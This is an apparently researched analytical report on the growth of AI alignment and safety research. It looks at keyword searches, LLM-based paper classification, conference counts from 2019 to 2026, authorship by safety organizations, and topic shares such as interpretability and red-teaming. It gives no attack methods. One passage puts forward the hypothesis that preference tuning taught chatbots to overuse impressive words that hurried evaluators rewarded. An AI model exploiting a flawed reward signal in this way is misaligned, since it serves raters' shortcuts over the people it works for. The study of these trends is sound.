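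Dönmez and Falenska list the 281 papers with their dates but don't give yearly totals. About 7 are from 2022, 16 from 2023, more than 120 from 2024, and more than 130 from the first seven months of 2025. The count rose more than sevenfold from 2023 to 2024, far more than the growth of the Anthology can explain. The preference group made up about a quarter of the papers in both 2024 and 2025, so in this sample it grew roughly in line with the other topics. That might not hold for the technical papers. Some of the jump may come from researchers adopting the word "alignment" for work on bias, morals or culture that they would previously have called something else.

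### AI writing tools and the word "align"

Many researchers now use language models to write or polish their abstracts, and these models use certain words more often than people do. If "align" is one of them, a search for the word will return more papers each year even if the research itself doesn't change.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of PubMed abstracts from 2024, and about 20% in computational fields. They studied 15.1 million abstracts, extending each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 in a straight line to 2024 and comparing this expected frequency with the actual one. In earlier years, the words far above their expected frequency were mostly nouns connected with research topics or events, such as "ebola" and "coronavirus".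 In 2024 almost all of them were style words, and two thirds of these 379 words were verbs.

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identifies 21 words that had become more common in PubMed abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT uses more than human authors do. One of them is "aligns", which rose 267%, from 1.55 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 5.68 in early 2024. Few biomedical abstracts are about AI alignment, so growth in that field can't explain much of the rise. "Align" and "alignment" are not on the list, but they may still have become more common, because Juzek and Ward tested only the 50 words with the steepest unexplained increases.

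"Aligns" is still a rare word, despite the high percentage. The abstracts in this study average about 195 words, so the increase means roughly 8 more abstracts in every 10,000. The same increase across the whole ACL Anthology search would add about 27 abstracts to the 3,344 that contain "align". The true number could be several times higher, because other forms of the verb may also have risen and newer models may use it more. When Juzek and Ward had models write biomedical abstracts, GPT-3.5 used "aligns" 6.7 times per million words and the later GPT-4o mini used it 20 times. The rate in arXiv abstracts, averaged over all years, was also 6.7.

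Preference tuning may be part of the cause. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried, badly paid evaluators could have rewarded answers for containing impressive words, which the models then learned to overuse. They found some support for this by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 2. ChatGPT's abstracts were much more predictable than human ones for the version with fine-tuning and RLHF, but not for the version without them. An experiment with 201 people was inconclusive.

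Computer science is probably more affected than biomedicine. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers in five disciplines and found that 796 of 14,484 words had surged since 2022, with the largest changes in computer science. "Align" is not among the ten surging words it charts. The frequency of a group of 20 such words in arXiv abstracts rose from 0.24% in 2015 to 0.55% in 2025. These words are about twice as common in abstracts as in the rest of a paper, so a search of abstracts is more exposed to the effect than a search of full texts.

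Correcting for this would be difficult, because the words that writing tools favour keep changing. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) tracked 80 terms, not including "align", in articles from the publisher MDPI. The share of articles containing "delve" rose from 0.5% in 2021 to 4.9% in 2024, then fell to 2.1% in 2025. Thirty of the 80 terms became less common in 2025, while others, such as "enhance", continued to rise. Even a sudden rise in "align" would not prove that writing tools were responsible. Kobak and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish between the possible causes of a word's rise, such as a new research topic or people picking up the models' vocabulary.

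Dönmez and Falenska's main protection was that students read the abstracts. A machine translation paper that says a result "aligns with" earlier work gains one keyword match, but the students would probably reject it even if it had another. Reading does not recover genuine alignment papers that the search missed in earlier years, though. An author who wrote in 2022 that a model "fits human preferences" would have one match, while an author whose writing assistant changed this to "aligns with human preferences" in 2025 would have two. Recall would then rise over time, and some of the apparent growth would come from wording alone.

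## A list of 114 safety keywords applied to twelve conferences

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studies how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together, which required a large collection of papers from both fields. Its keyword list is much longer than Dönmez and Falenska's seven common words, and its terms are mostly narrower. Roytburg and Miller used a language model to read the search results, whereas Dönmez and Falenska used students.

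The corpus has 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025. It covers four general conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), five language-processing venues and three smaller meetings. The smaller meetings are AIES and FAccT (ethics and fairness) and SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning). The corpus includes workshop papers, demos and tutorials that appear in the proceedings, but no preprints, partly to avoid counting a paper twice. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML are missing because the proceedings were not yet available.

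Roytburg and Miller wrote 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and 11,831 papers matched at least one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each title and abstract to remove papers that weren't mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442.

### A list without the word "alignment"

The keywords come from surveys of the two fields, and two graduate researchers reviewed them. Roytburg and Miller print only 81 of the 114 safety terms. These include "reward hacking", "jailbreaking", "scalable oversight", "existential risk", "AI alignment research", "value misalignment" and "human feedback", but not "alignment" by itself, "RLHF", "DPO" or any phrase with "preference". "Alignment" could be one of the other 33 terms, but this is unlikely because words beginning with "align" occur in almost one in ten ACL Anthology abstracts, and only 11.7% of the Anthology papers matched any of the 216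 keywords.

Leaving out the word "alignment" on its own excludes most papers on aligning scans, captions or translated sentences, but also some of the research that the word now describes. Few abstracts contain the exact phrase "AI alignment research", and an abstract that mentions only "AI alignment" would not match that keyword. A paper on aligning a model with the values of a particular culture would be included only if it matched another keyword.

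The list finds preference-tuning papers mainly through the keyword "human feedback", which works well for the early ones. The phrase appears in Ouyang and colleagues' title and in Rafailov and colleagues' abstract, so the list finds both papers, unlike a search for the noun "alignment". But a later variant of DPO may mention only "preference optimization" or "preference pairs". If authors have gradually stopped mentioning human feedback when they explain their methods, the list finds a falling share of preference-tuning papers, and its counts understate their growth.

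Most of the printed safety terms are specific, but a few are very common. "Testing" and "validation" could appear in a paper on almost anything, "phase transitions" is a term from physics, and "model organism" usually means an animal such as a fruit fly or a mouse. These common terms probably account for a large share of the matches. CSET searched 2.3 million AI publications from 2010 to 2021 for just 13 words linked to trustworthy AI, such as "reliability", "safety" and "bias", and 14% of the papers contained at least one. Many of these papers used the words in other senses. A significant minority of those with "safety" were about using AI to make something else safer, and "bias" was used as a technical term as often as it was used to mean discrimination.

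### The test on 225 papers

Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers. The safety keywords had a recall of 90.7% and a false positive rate of 41.3%. The ethics keywords did worse, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 56%.

The recall figures are probably too high. The safety and ethics papers came from the reference lists of the same surveys that supplied the keywords, so they are likely to share the surveys' vocabulary.

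With a false positive rate of 41.3%, most results of a real search would be irrelevant if only a small share of papers were about safety. Suppose 50 papers in 1,000 are about safety. The keywords would find 45 of them, along with 393 of the 950 others, so only about 10% of the results would be relevant. If 200 of the 1,000 papers were about safety, the same error rates would make 35% of the results relevant. The test has equal numbers of safety papers and unrelated papers, so the share would be 69%.

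The search of the corpus can't have had the test's false positive rate of 41.3%, because the safety keywords alone would then have matched more than 42,000 papers. The safety and ethics keywords together matched only 11,831, or 11.6% of the corpus. The test papers therefore can't be representative of the corpus.

The 41.3% rate is hard to explain. Roytburg and Miller say they sampled the 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS, where 12.8% of all papers matched a keyword from either list. About 10 of the 75 should have matched, but a rate of 41.3% means that 31 matched a safety keyword. If they also counted the 75 ethics papers as negatives, the rate means 62 of 150, but then about 50 of the ethics papers must have matched a safety keyword. In the final collection, only 17% of the papers with an ethics keyword also have a safety one. The sample may not have been random, or the test may have matched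 words more loosely than the real search did.

The second filter gives a better estimate. If Gemini's decisions were right, 54% of the papers that matched a keyword were relevant, and the false positive rate for both lists together was under 6%.

### What the language model removed

Gemini received the papers in batches of eight, with a definition of each field and a warning not to rely on keywords. The definition of safety covers the technical problems of making advanced AI robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended, and explicitly includes value alignment, robustness and interpretability. Gemini had to reject papers that merely apply AI in another field and datasets or surveys that add nothing new on safety or ethics.

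Two people checked 120 of Gemini's decisions. One agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113, and the two agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that is the raw agreement rate, 111 divided by 120. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and would be lower. The check still suggests that Gemini applied the paper's definition well. It doesn't measure how many relevant papers the keywords missed, because Gemini classified only papers that matched the keywords.

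The share of matching papers that survived this step varies enormously between venues. The percentages below are calculated from Roytburg and Miller's counts.

| Venue | Papers | Matched a keyword | Kept by Gemini | Share of matches kept | Share of all papers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 35% | 4.1% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% | 6.7% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 76% | 5.5% |
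| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 90% | 5.1% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% | 5.7% |
| AIES | 583 | 560 | 535 | 96% | 91.8% |
| FAccT | 890 | 843 | 814 | 97% | 91.5% |
| SaTML | 130 | 115 | 112 | 97% | 86.2% |
| Total | 102,329 | 11,831 | 6,442 | 54% | 6.3% |

(The venue figures for keyword matches add up to 11,746, which is 85 fewer than the stated total.)

The low figure for the Anthology makes sense because "hate speech", "misinformation" and "content moderation" are all ethics keywords, and language researchers build many tools to detect such content. Gemini would reject most papers on these tools as applications.

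The gap between ICLR and NeurIPS is much stranger, because the two conferences publish similar research. Only 5.8% of ICLR papers matched a keyword, compared with 12.8% at NeurIPS, yet Gemini kept nearly all of the ICLR papers and about half of the NeurIPS ones. The final shares are close, at 5.7% and 6.7%. The ICLR and ICML papers may have been partly screened before Roytburg and Miller counted the keyword matches, which could explain the gap. Whatever the reason, the keyword counts are not comparable between conferences, so the final counts are safer to use.

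The keywords were hardly needed at AIES and FAccT, where Gemini kept more than nine papers in ten. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used no keywords to find ethics papers and included all 1,770 papers from these two conferences. This gives high precision but poor recall, since Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 papers that matched only ethics keywords, and at most 1,349 of them could have come from AIES and FAccT. Safety has no comparable conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 from individual researchers and a list of 35 labs and other sources. The number of safety papers therefore depends on which labs they chose, as with Riedel and Deibel's database.

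Roytburg and Miller labelled the 6,442 papers by their keywords. The 2,874 that matched only safety terms count as safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics terms count as ethics, and the other 609 count as mixed. Under this rule, a paper on fairness whose only keyword is "interpretability" counts as safety.

With these labels, 83% of co-authorship links were between authors in the same camp. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, only slightly more than the 53% found when the labels were shuffled at random. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five co-authorship steps, but the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was even lower, at 15.0%. Part of the apparent divide may therefore be due to weak connections among ethics researchers themselves.

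Roytburg and Miller's combined yearly totals for safety and ethics rose from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,181 in 2023 and 1,871 in 2024. The 2025 total of 1,275 is lower only because the NeurIPS and ICML papers are missing. The increase from 2020 to 2024 was 3.7-fold, but the conferences also grew. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) shows that main-track papers at ten overlapping conferences roughly doubled over the same period. The combined share of safety and ethics papers may therefore have risen by about three quarters.

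### The same papers under a narrower definition

Silva and Oduro also used a language model to classify papers, but with a much narrower definition of safety. They could match 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers to their own corpus by title, venue and year, and compared the labels. On ethics the two studies mostly agreed, with 81% of the ethics papers keeping that label. On safety they did not. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller's data classed as safety:

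- 27% were still safety
- 31% moved to reliability, a class for robustness, uncertainty and explanation in narrower or deployed models
- 32% moved to general machine learning
- 10% moved to ethics

The narrow definition covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to prevent dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Under this definition, a method for defending a language model against attacks counts as safety, but a method for defending an image classifier counts as reliability. Interpretability research counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models work.

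Even the 27% is a high estimate, because it comes from a first screening in which the model had to keep unclear papers as safety or ethics. Across the whole corpus, a closer reading confirmed only 69% of the papers screened as safety. At that rate, the 27% would fall to about 19%.

Whether the papers that moved to reliability count as safety papers depends on the definition, and including them under the broad one gives 58%. The third that moved to general machine learning is harder to explain, because that class is for papers with no focus on safety, ethics or reliability. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give the example of conservative reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes cautious estimates of future reward. One of the two models may also have misclassified some of them. But Roytburg and Miller's checkers agreed with more than 90%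 of Gemini's decisions, which would be surprising if a third of the safety papers it accepted were clearly not about safety. The checkers probably interpreted "behave as intended" broadly, as Gemini did.

The disagreement is largest at NeurIPS, where most of the technical work appears. Silva and Oduro classified only 37% of the matched papers there as either safety or ethics, compared with 97% at FAccT.

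### The case for each definition

Silva and Oduro trace the broad definition to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which divides the field into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", such as using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rare events can do great damage, as when a self-driving car fails to recognize an unusual stop sign, and that such events may become more extreme as AI operates in more complex settings. Robustness also matters for the other areas, because a detector meant to catch malicious use is of little use if an attacker can fool it.

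Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, make a different argument for breadth. They worry that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers who have other reasons to work on it, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt those risks resist safety measures in general. In their review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. Their search terms included any word beginning with "robust", so this result shows that plenty of such work exists, but not that it belongs in the same category as work on deceptive models. Their broad query also returned many papers they couldn't use. They rejected 86% of the 2,783 papers they found, of which 2,666 came from the search and 117 from citations.

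Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition, which they don't endorse, because AI companies use something like it to decide which risks require action. Their paper criticizes the field for treating harm to Black communities as outside safety, and they needed the prevailing definition to test that claim. They also wanted to avoid counting general improvements in reliability as safety research.

For that second reason they cite *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. Ren and colleagues, who include Hendrycks, combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score and correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, two tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences. The ordinary benchmarks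 had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A larger model could therefore score better on "alignment" without any safety research, and Ren and colleagues argue that safety research should mean goals that are measurably separate from general capability.

This is a good argument for a narrower definition, but not for the one Silva and Oduro chose. Their safety class includes training models on human preferences, which Ren and colleagues found to be strongly linked with capability. Silva and Oduro put uncertainty estimation in their reliability class, yet one standard measure of whether a language model's stated confidence matches its accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. Sorting papers by Ren and colleagues' criterion would move some preference tuning out of the safety class and some reliability research back into it.

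## The growth in safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019 to 2026

The AI Safety Research Tracker (2026) used a language model to identify safety papers from the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It counted 9 in 2019 and 999 in 2026. Because the model classified papers by topic, the count does not depend on guessing which words safety researchers will use, as a keyword search does. It therefore does not measure how many papers use the word "alignment".

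### How the tracker classifies papers

The corpus has 55,794 papers, covering ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The tracker's makers used a model called DeepSeek V4 Flash to put each paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning work on misalignment and on frontier models (the most capable ones)
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
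- general capabilities, which takes in the rest of machine learning

These classes resemble Silva and Oduro's, so "safety" has a narrow meaning here too. A paper on chatbots that invent facts would normally go in the second class, and one on biased hiring software in the third.

The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored it on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to the paper. The yearly totals count every safety paper equally, whatever its score. The score doesn't measure relevance to catastrophic risk. The creators wanted to score that too, but found that language models judged it poorly and that people sometimes disagreed about it.

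They revised the model's instructions until the results seemed fair by their own criteria, and they published the model's reasoning for every safety paper. Their write-up gives no error rates from a comparison with human readers. However, the model classed only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety in 2019, so its false positive rate that year was at most 0.33%.

The limit is much looser for later years, and mistakes may have become more common. A 2019 paper on recognizing street signs is easy to reject, but a 2026 paper on getting a chatbot to admit uncertainty is much closer to the boundary, which the makers call "inherently fuzzy".

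The counts for the early years could have errors in the other direction. Early papers on learning from human preferences often didn't describe the work as alignment, so a model given only the abstract might well class them as general capabilities. That would make the 2019 count too low and overstate the growth since.

### From 9 papers to 999

The first four columns below are the tracker's figures. The last two show how much the number of accepted papers and the safety share changed from the year before.

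| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Change in accepted papers | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | ×1.4 | ×2.1 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | ×1.3 | ×0.9 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | ×1.1 | ×1.4 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | ×1.3 | ×1.6 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | ×1.3 | ×2.7 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | ×1.4 | ×1.5 |
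| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | ×1.0 | ×1.4 |

The totals for accepted papers look reliable. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) separately counted main-track papers at these conferences up to 2025. Its totals are within about 1% of the tracker's in every year except 2021, when the tracker's total is 303 higher.

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold from 2019 to 2026, mostly because they became a larger share of accepted papers. That share grew about 25-fold, while the total number of accepted papers grew about 4.4-fold. If the share had stayed at its 2019 level, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999.

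The 2026 figures are incomplete because the count ended before NeurIPS 2026. ICLR and ICML alone nearly match the 2025 total for all three conferences only because both have become so large. The conference statistics site Paper Copilot puts ICLR's 2026 total at 5,343 accepted papers in its *Venue Summary*, and Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026) puts ICML's at more than 6,500. By Khanbayov and Kurban's count, the two conferences accepted a combined 1,269 papers in 2019, so they have grown more than ninefold. The 4.4-fold figure greatly understates their growth because it compares three conferences in 2019 with two in 2026.

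The safety share is less affected, since the makers found similar shares at all three conferences. If NeurIPS 2026 accepted as many papers as NeurIPS 2025, and 8.3% of them were about safety, the total for 2026 would be about 1,440 safety papers. In 2025, the last complete year, there were 83 times as many safety papers as in 2019, because the conferences accepted 4.5 times as many papers and the safety share was 18 times as high.

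These multiples are all unstable because the 2019 baseline is only nine papers. If the papers accepted in 2019 were a random draw from the research of the time, a count of nine would be compatible with an expected number between about 4 and 17. The share could then have grown anywhere from 13-fold to 55-fold, even if the model made no mistakes. Combining the first three years gives a firmer baseline of 66 papers out of 11,044, or 0.6%, and the 2026 share is 14 times that. From 2022, just before the rapid growth began, to 2026, the share rose 8.7-fold.

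### The jump between 2023 and 2024

The number of safety papers rose most sharply in 2024, from 101 to 370. The conferences accepted about a third more papers overall that year, so the safety share rose 2.7-fold. In 2025 the number of safety papers grew by another 374, more than the 2024 increase of 269, although from a higher base.

The rise is much smaller under a broader definition. Roytburg and Miller's combined total for safety and ethics, from a larger set of conferences, grew by only 58% between the same two years. Part of the tracker's steeper rise must therefore come from the kind of work its narrow class covers, much of which is about language models.

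#### ChatGPT and the delay before publication

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Submissions to ICLR 2023 had closed two months earlier, so ICLR 2024 was the first edition whose papers ChatGPT could have influenced. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) also calls 2024 the first year language models affected ICLR's peer reviews. Authors had two months to respond to the release before the ICML 2023 deadline in January and less than six before the NeurIPS 2023 deadline in May, but at least ten before any of the 2024 deadlines. If ChatGPT prompted a wave of safety research, most of it should have appeared in 2024, and the tracker's figures are consistent with this.

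Timing alone is weak evidence that ChatGPT was the main cause of the growth, because OpenAI also released GPT-4 in March 2023 and prominent researchers signed public statements about the dangers of AI that spring. Comparing the three conferences within 2023 would be a better test. If ChatGPT was the main cause, the share of safety papers should have been higher at NeurIPS in December than at ICLR in May. Even that comparison could not separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the other events of early 2023.

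#### More research on language models

Two studies have measured the growth of language-model research. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find papers on language models at 77 computer science conferences. The number rose from 2,027 in 2022 to 3,854 in 2023 and 7,109 in 2024. By then, such papers made up around 20% of the programme at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. Khanbayov and Kurban searched for the phrase "language model" in keywords they extracted automatically from papers at five conferences, and found fewer than 340 papers a year up to 2022, 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

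Authors' keywords at ICLR changed just as quickly. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview* lists the eight most common, and none concerns language models. In its *ICLR 2024 Venue Overview*, "Large Language Models" ranks first, with 223 uses.

This trend began before ChatGPT, however. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) ranked ICLR keywords by year after merging abbreviations with their full forms. "Large language model" entered the top 20 in 2023, among papers submitted two months before ChatGPT came out.

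Safety papers grew faster than language-model papers. From 2023 to 2024, safety papers increased 3.7-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for the language-model papers that Xia and colleagues counted. From 2023 to 2025, they increased 7.4-fold, compared with 3.9-fold for language-model papers in Khanbayov and Kurban's data. The ratio of safety papers to language-model papers therefore about doubled in both periods, though these comparisons are rough because the sets of conferences differ.

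The rest has two likely causes. People who worked on language models may have become more interested in safety, and the tracker's definition may have moved some existing work into the safety class. That class is defined partly by frontier models, so a researcher who switched from fooling image classifiers to fooling chatbots could move from "reliability" to "safety" without any change in motive. The tracker's makers could estimate this effect by reading a sample of the 2024 safety papers and checking what the same authors had published in 2021.

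#### Open model weights

In February 2023, Meta gave researchers the weights of Llama, which are the numbers the model learned in training. It released Llama 2's weights more widely in July, in time for the ICLR 2024 deadline. Anyone with a model's weights can examine its internal workings or train it further, so universities could now use capable models for work that a company's chat interface does not allow, such as interpretability, the tracker's largest safety topic.

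Xia and colleagues found that technology companies published the most language-model papers in the early years, but that universities such as Tsinghua and Nanyang Technological University were among the leaders by 2024. They suggest access to open models as a likely reason, along with collaboration with industry and a wider focus on AI at universities. They did not test any of these explanations, so the case for open weights rests on timing and plausibility. One test would be to compare the growth of safety papers that need a model's weights with that of papers that need only its answers.

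#### New submission categories

When authors submit a paper, they choose a subject area from a list. A new area for safety could not have directly changed how the tracker classified papers, because its model used only titles and abstracts. The new area might still have encouraged authors to submit safety papers, or helped those papers reach reviewers who valued the subject. Testing this would require knowing how many safety papers the conferences rejected, but the tracker covers only accepted papers.

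A general drop in selectivity is easier to rule out, at least at ICLR. Its acceptance rate was 32% in 2023 and 31% in 2024, and ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025) gives 32% for 2025. ICLR accepted more papers because it received more. Safety papers may still have become easier to publish relative to other papers, which the overall rate would not show.

Of these explanations, the growth of language-model research has the best evidence, although it seems to account for only part of the jump.

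### Who wrote the papers

The tracker's makers also looked for links between the papers and organizations that work on or fund AI safety. They searched the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for names on a list of organizations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment of support or a passing mention.

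In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a detected link to a tracked safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text could be retrieved had one, or 16%. The number of papers with such a link grew 30-fold, while the number without one rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the total increase.

The makers describe the organizations' share as "slightly shrinking", which seems too mild for a fall from 56% in 2019 to 16% in 2026. The 2019 figure rests on only nine papers, but the decline is also substantial when 2026 is compared with all the earlier years together. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers from all years have a link to the organizations. Subtracting the 2026 papers leaves about 450 of 1,350, or a third, so the 2026 share is about half the average for 2019 to 2025.

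These figures are a lower bound, because the search missed organizations not on the list and credits deep in an appendix. The people who compiled the figures estimate that the search missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share by only one or two percentage points.

The ranking of organizations depends on the rule for crediting papers. When the makers assigned each paper to the organization that led the work, the top three were MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers (48 papers), the Montreal research institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Counting every paper with at least one affiliated author puts the companies well ahead, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. The makers applied the first rule more generously to non-profits than to companies. They credited Mila with some papers that its members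 only co-authored or mentored, but credited a company only if its own staff led the paper.

Open Philanthropy is the most often acknowledged philanthropic funder, appearing in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute with 8. Even if all 120 papers came from 2024 to 2026, they would make up only 6% of the safety papers from those years.

The authorship figures show that most of the new papers came from outside safety organizations, although those organizations also published much more. This suggests that the growth wasn't simply a result of safety organizations hiring more people and funding more projects. It fits better with many language-model researchers taking up safety topics. The figures don't show why they did so, and some researchers with no formal link to a safety organization may still have taken project ideas from its published work.

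### Counts of the word itself

The tracker's series could rise even if nobody used the word "alignment", so it is only indirect evidence about the keyword.

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of "alignment" in the titles, abstracts or author keywords of papers at these three conferences. The closest is Kim and colleagues' ranking of ICLR keywords from 2018 to 2025, which covers all submissions except those rejected without review. "Alignment" first entered the top 20 in 2025, along with "foundation model", "evaluation", "benchmark" and "in-context learning". Their charts show a keyword's share only for years when it was in the top 20, so they include just one year for "alignment" and can't show a trend. The ranking also combines all senses of the word.

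Other lists suggest that "alignment" is still far from the most popular keywords. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* ranks "Diffusion Models" eighth, with 161 uses in a year with 11,672 submissions. "Alignment" is not in the top eight, so no single spelling of it can have more than 161 uses. The site counts different spellings separately, though, so "alignment", "Alignment" and "LLM alignment" could have more than 161 uses combined. Khanbayov and Kurban's 20 most popular topics for 2017 to 2025 don't include "alignment" either, even though their score gives extra weight to rapid recent growth.

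Neither Language Log's five-year totals nor Dönmez and Falenska's search of language-processing papers fills the gap.

A count of papers with "align" in their titles can include unrelated work and miss relevant work. At ICLR 2025, *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, about how easily attackers can undo a language model's safety training, won an outstanding paper award. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, from a decade earlier, was runner-up for the Test of Time award. A title search for "align" finds both, although the second is about matching words between languages. The search misses *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, another of the year's outstanding papers, which deals with preference tuning and mentions "alignment" in its abstract but not its title.

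A proper count at ICLR could use the dataset from *Learning representations of learning representations* (2024), which contains the abstracts of all ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024. Searching it for "alignment" would be quick, and reading a sample of the matches from each year would show which senses of the word had become more common. Because the dataset includes rejected papers, it could also show whether authors were writing more about alignment or reviewers were accepting a larger share of those papers.

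## How much of the growth is preference tuning and how much is catastrophic risk

The growth in safety papers could come from very different kinds of work. Preference tuning may only make a chatbot more useful, while catastrophic-risk research deals with dangers such as loss of control, deceptive models or help with weapons. Two studies, the tracker and Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?*, sorted conference papers on safety by topic. In both, about a fifth of the safety papers are on training models to behave as intended, and very few are on the topics most obviously connected with catastrophe. Both results depend heavily on how one groups the topics.

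### A second count of safety papers

Silva and Oduro collected main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences. Four cover machine learning or AI in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three cover ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). They left out workshops, demos, and tracks for datasets and benchmarks. After they dropped 54 papers without a usable abstract, 69,290 papers remained.

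A DeepSeek model first sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning from their titles and abstracts, keeping doubtful papers as safety or ethics. This left 3,172 safety candidates. A second version of the model, given longer instructions, then scored how central safety was to each candidate. A score of 1 meant a side note, 2 meant one of several equal goals, and 3 meant the main goal. Removing the papers that scored 1 left 2,182. The model also gave each paper a main topic and could add a second.

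Confirmed safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. The tracker's makers found almost the same safety share for 2025, 6.1%. In both studies, the share rose about 2.7-fold between 2023 and 2024.

To test the labels, Silva and Oduro had Gemma 4, a model from a different family than DeepSeek, classify samples from both stages. With the samples weighted to represent the whole corpus, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics 98% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. They agreed less, 85% of the time, on whether safety or ethics was a real goal of the papers that passed the first stage. Kappa there was only 0.46, because DeepSeek passed 77% of the candidates and two models that pass most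 papers will often agree by chance. These figures imply that Gemma would have passed about 90%.

One of the researchers then reviewed all 131 disagreements between the two models on the labels behind the main findings. On whether safety or ethics was a real goal, the researcher agreed with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases, which supports the stricter total. On the first stage, the researcher agreed with DeepSeek in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, DeepSeek had kept papers it should have dropped, which the second stage is meant to remove. The check can't reveal mistakes that both models made, and it did not cover the topic labels.

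The second stage makes the measured growth much larger. Every year, the share of papers passing the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the confirmed share. Silva and Oduro correctly conclude that the lenient first stage did not create the trend, but a 1.5-point gap matters much more when the confirmed share is 0.5% than when it is 6.4%. With that gap, the first-stage share would have risen about fourfold, from about 2% to about 8%, while the confirmed share rose thirteenfold.

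About three quarters of the 2020 candidates must have failed the second stage, compared with about a fifth in 2025. Safety may have become more central to these papers, or the 2020 papers may have described the same concerns in words that the model did not classify as a safety goal.

### The topics of the safety papers

The table compares the two breakdowns. The tracker's total is for 2019 to 2026 at three conferences.

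| Topic | Silva and Oduro | Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check) | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
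| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 (4.2%) | no such category |
| Agent foundations (the theory of how idealized agents reason and choose) | 37 (1.7%) | 27 (1.2%) |
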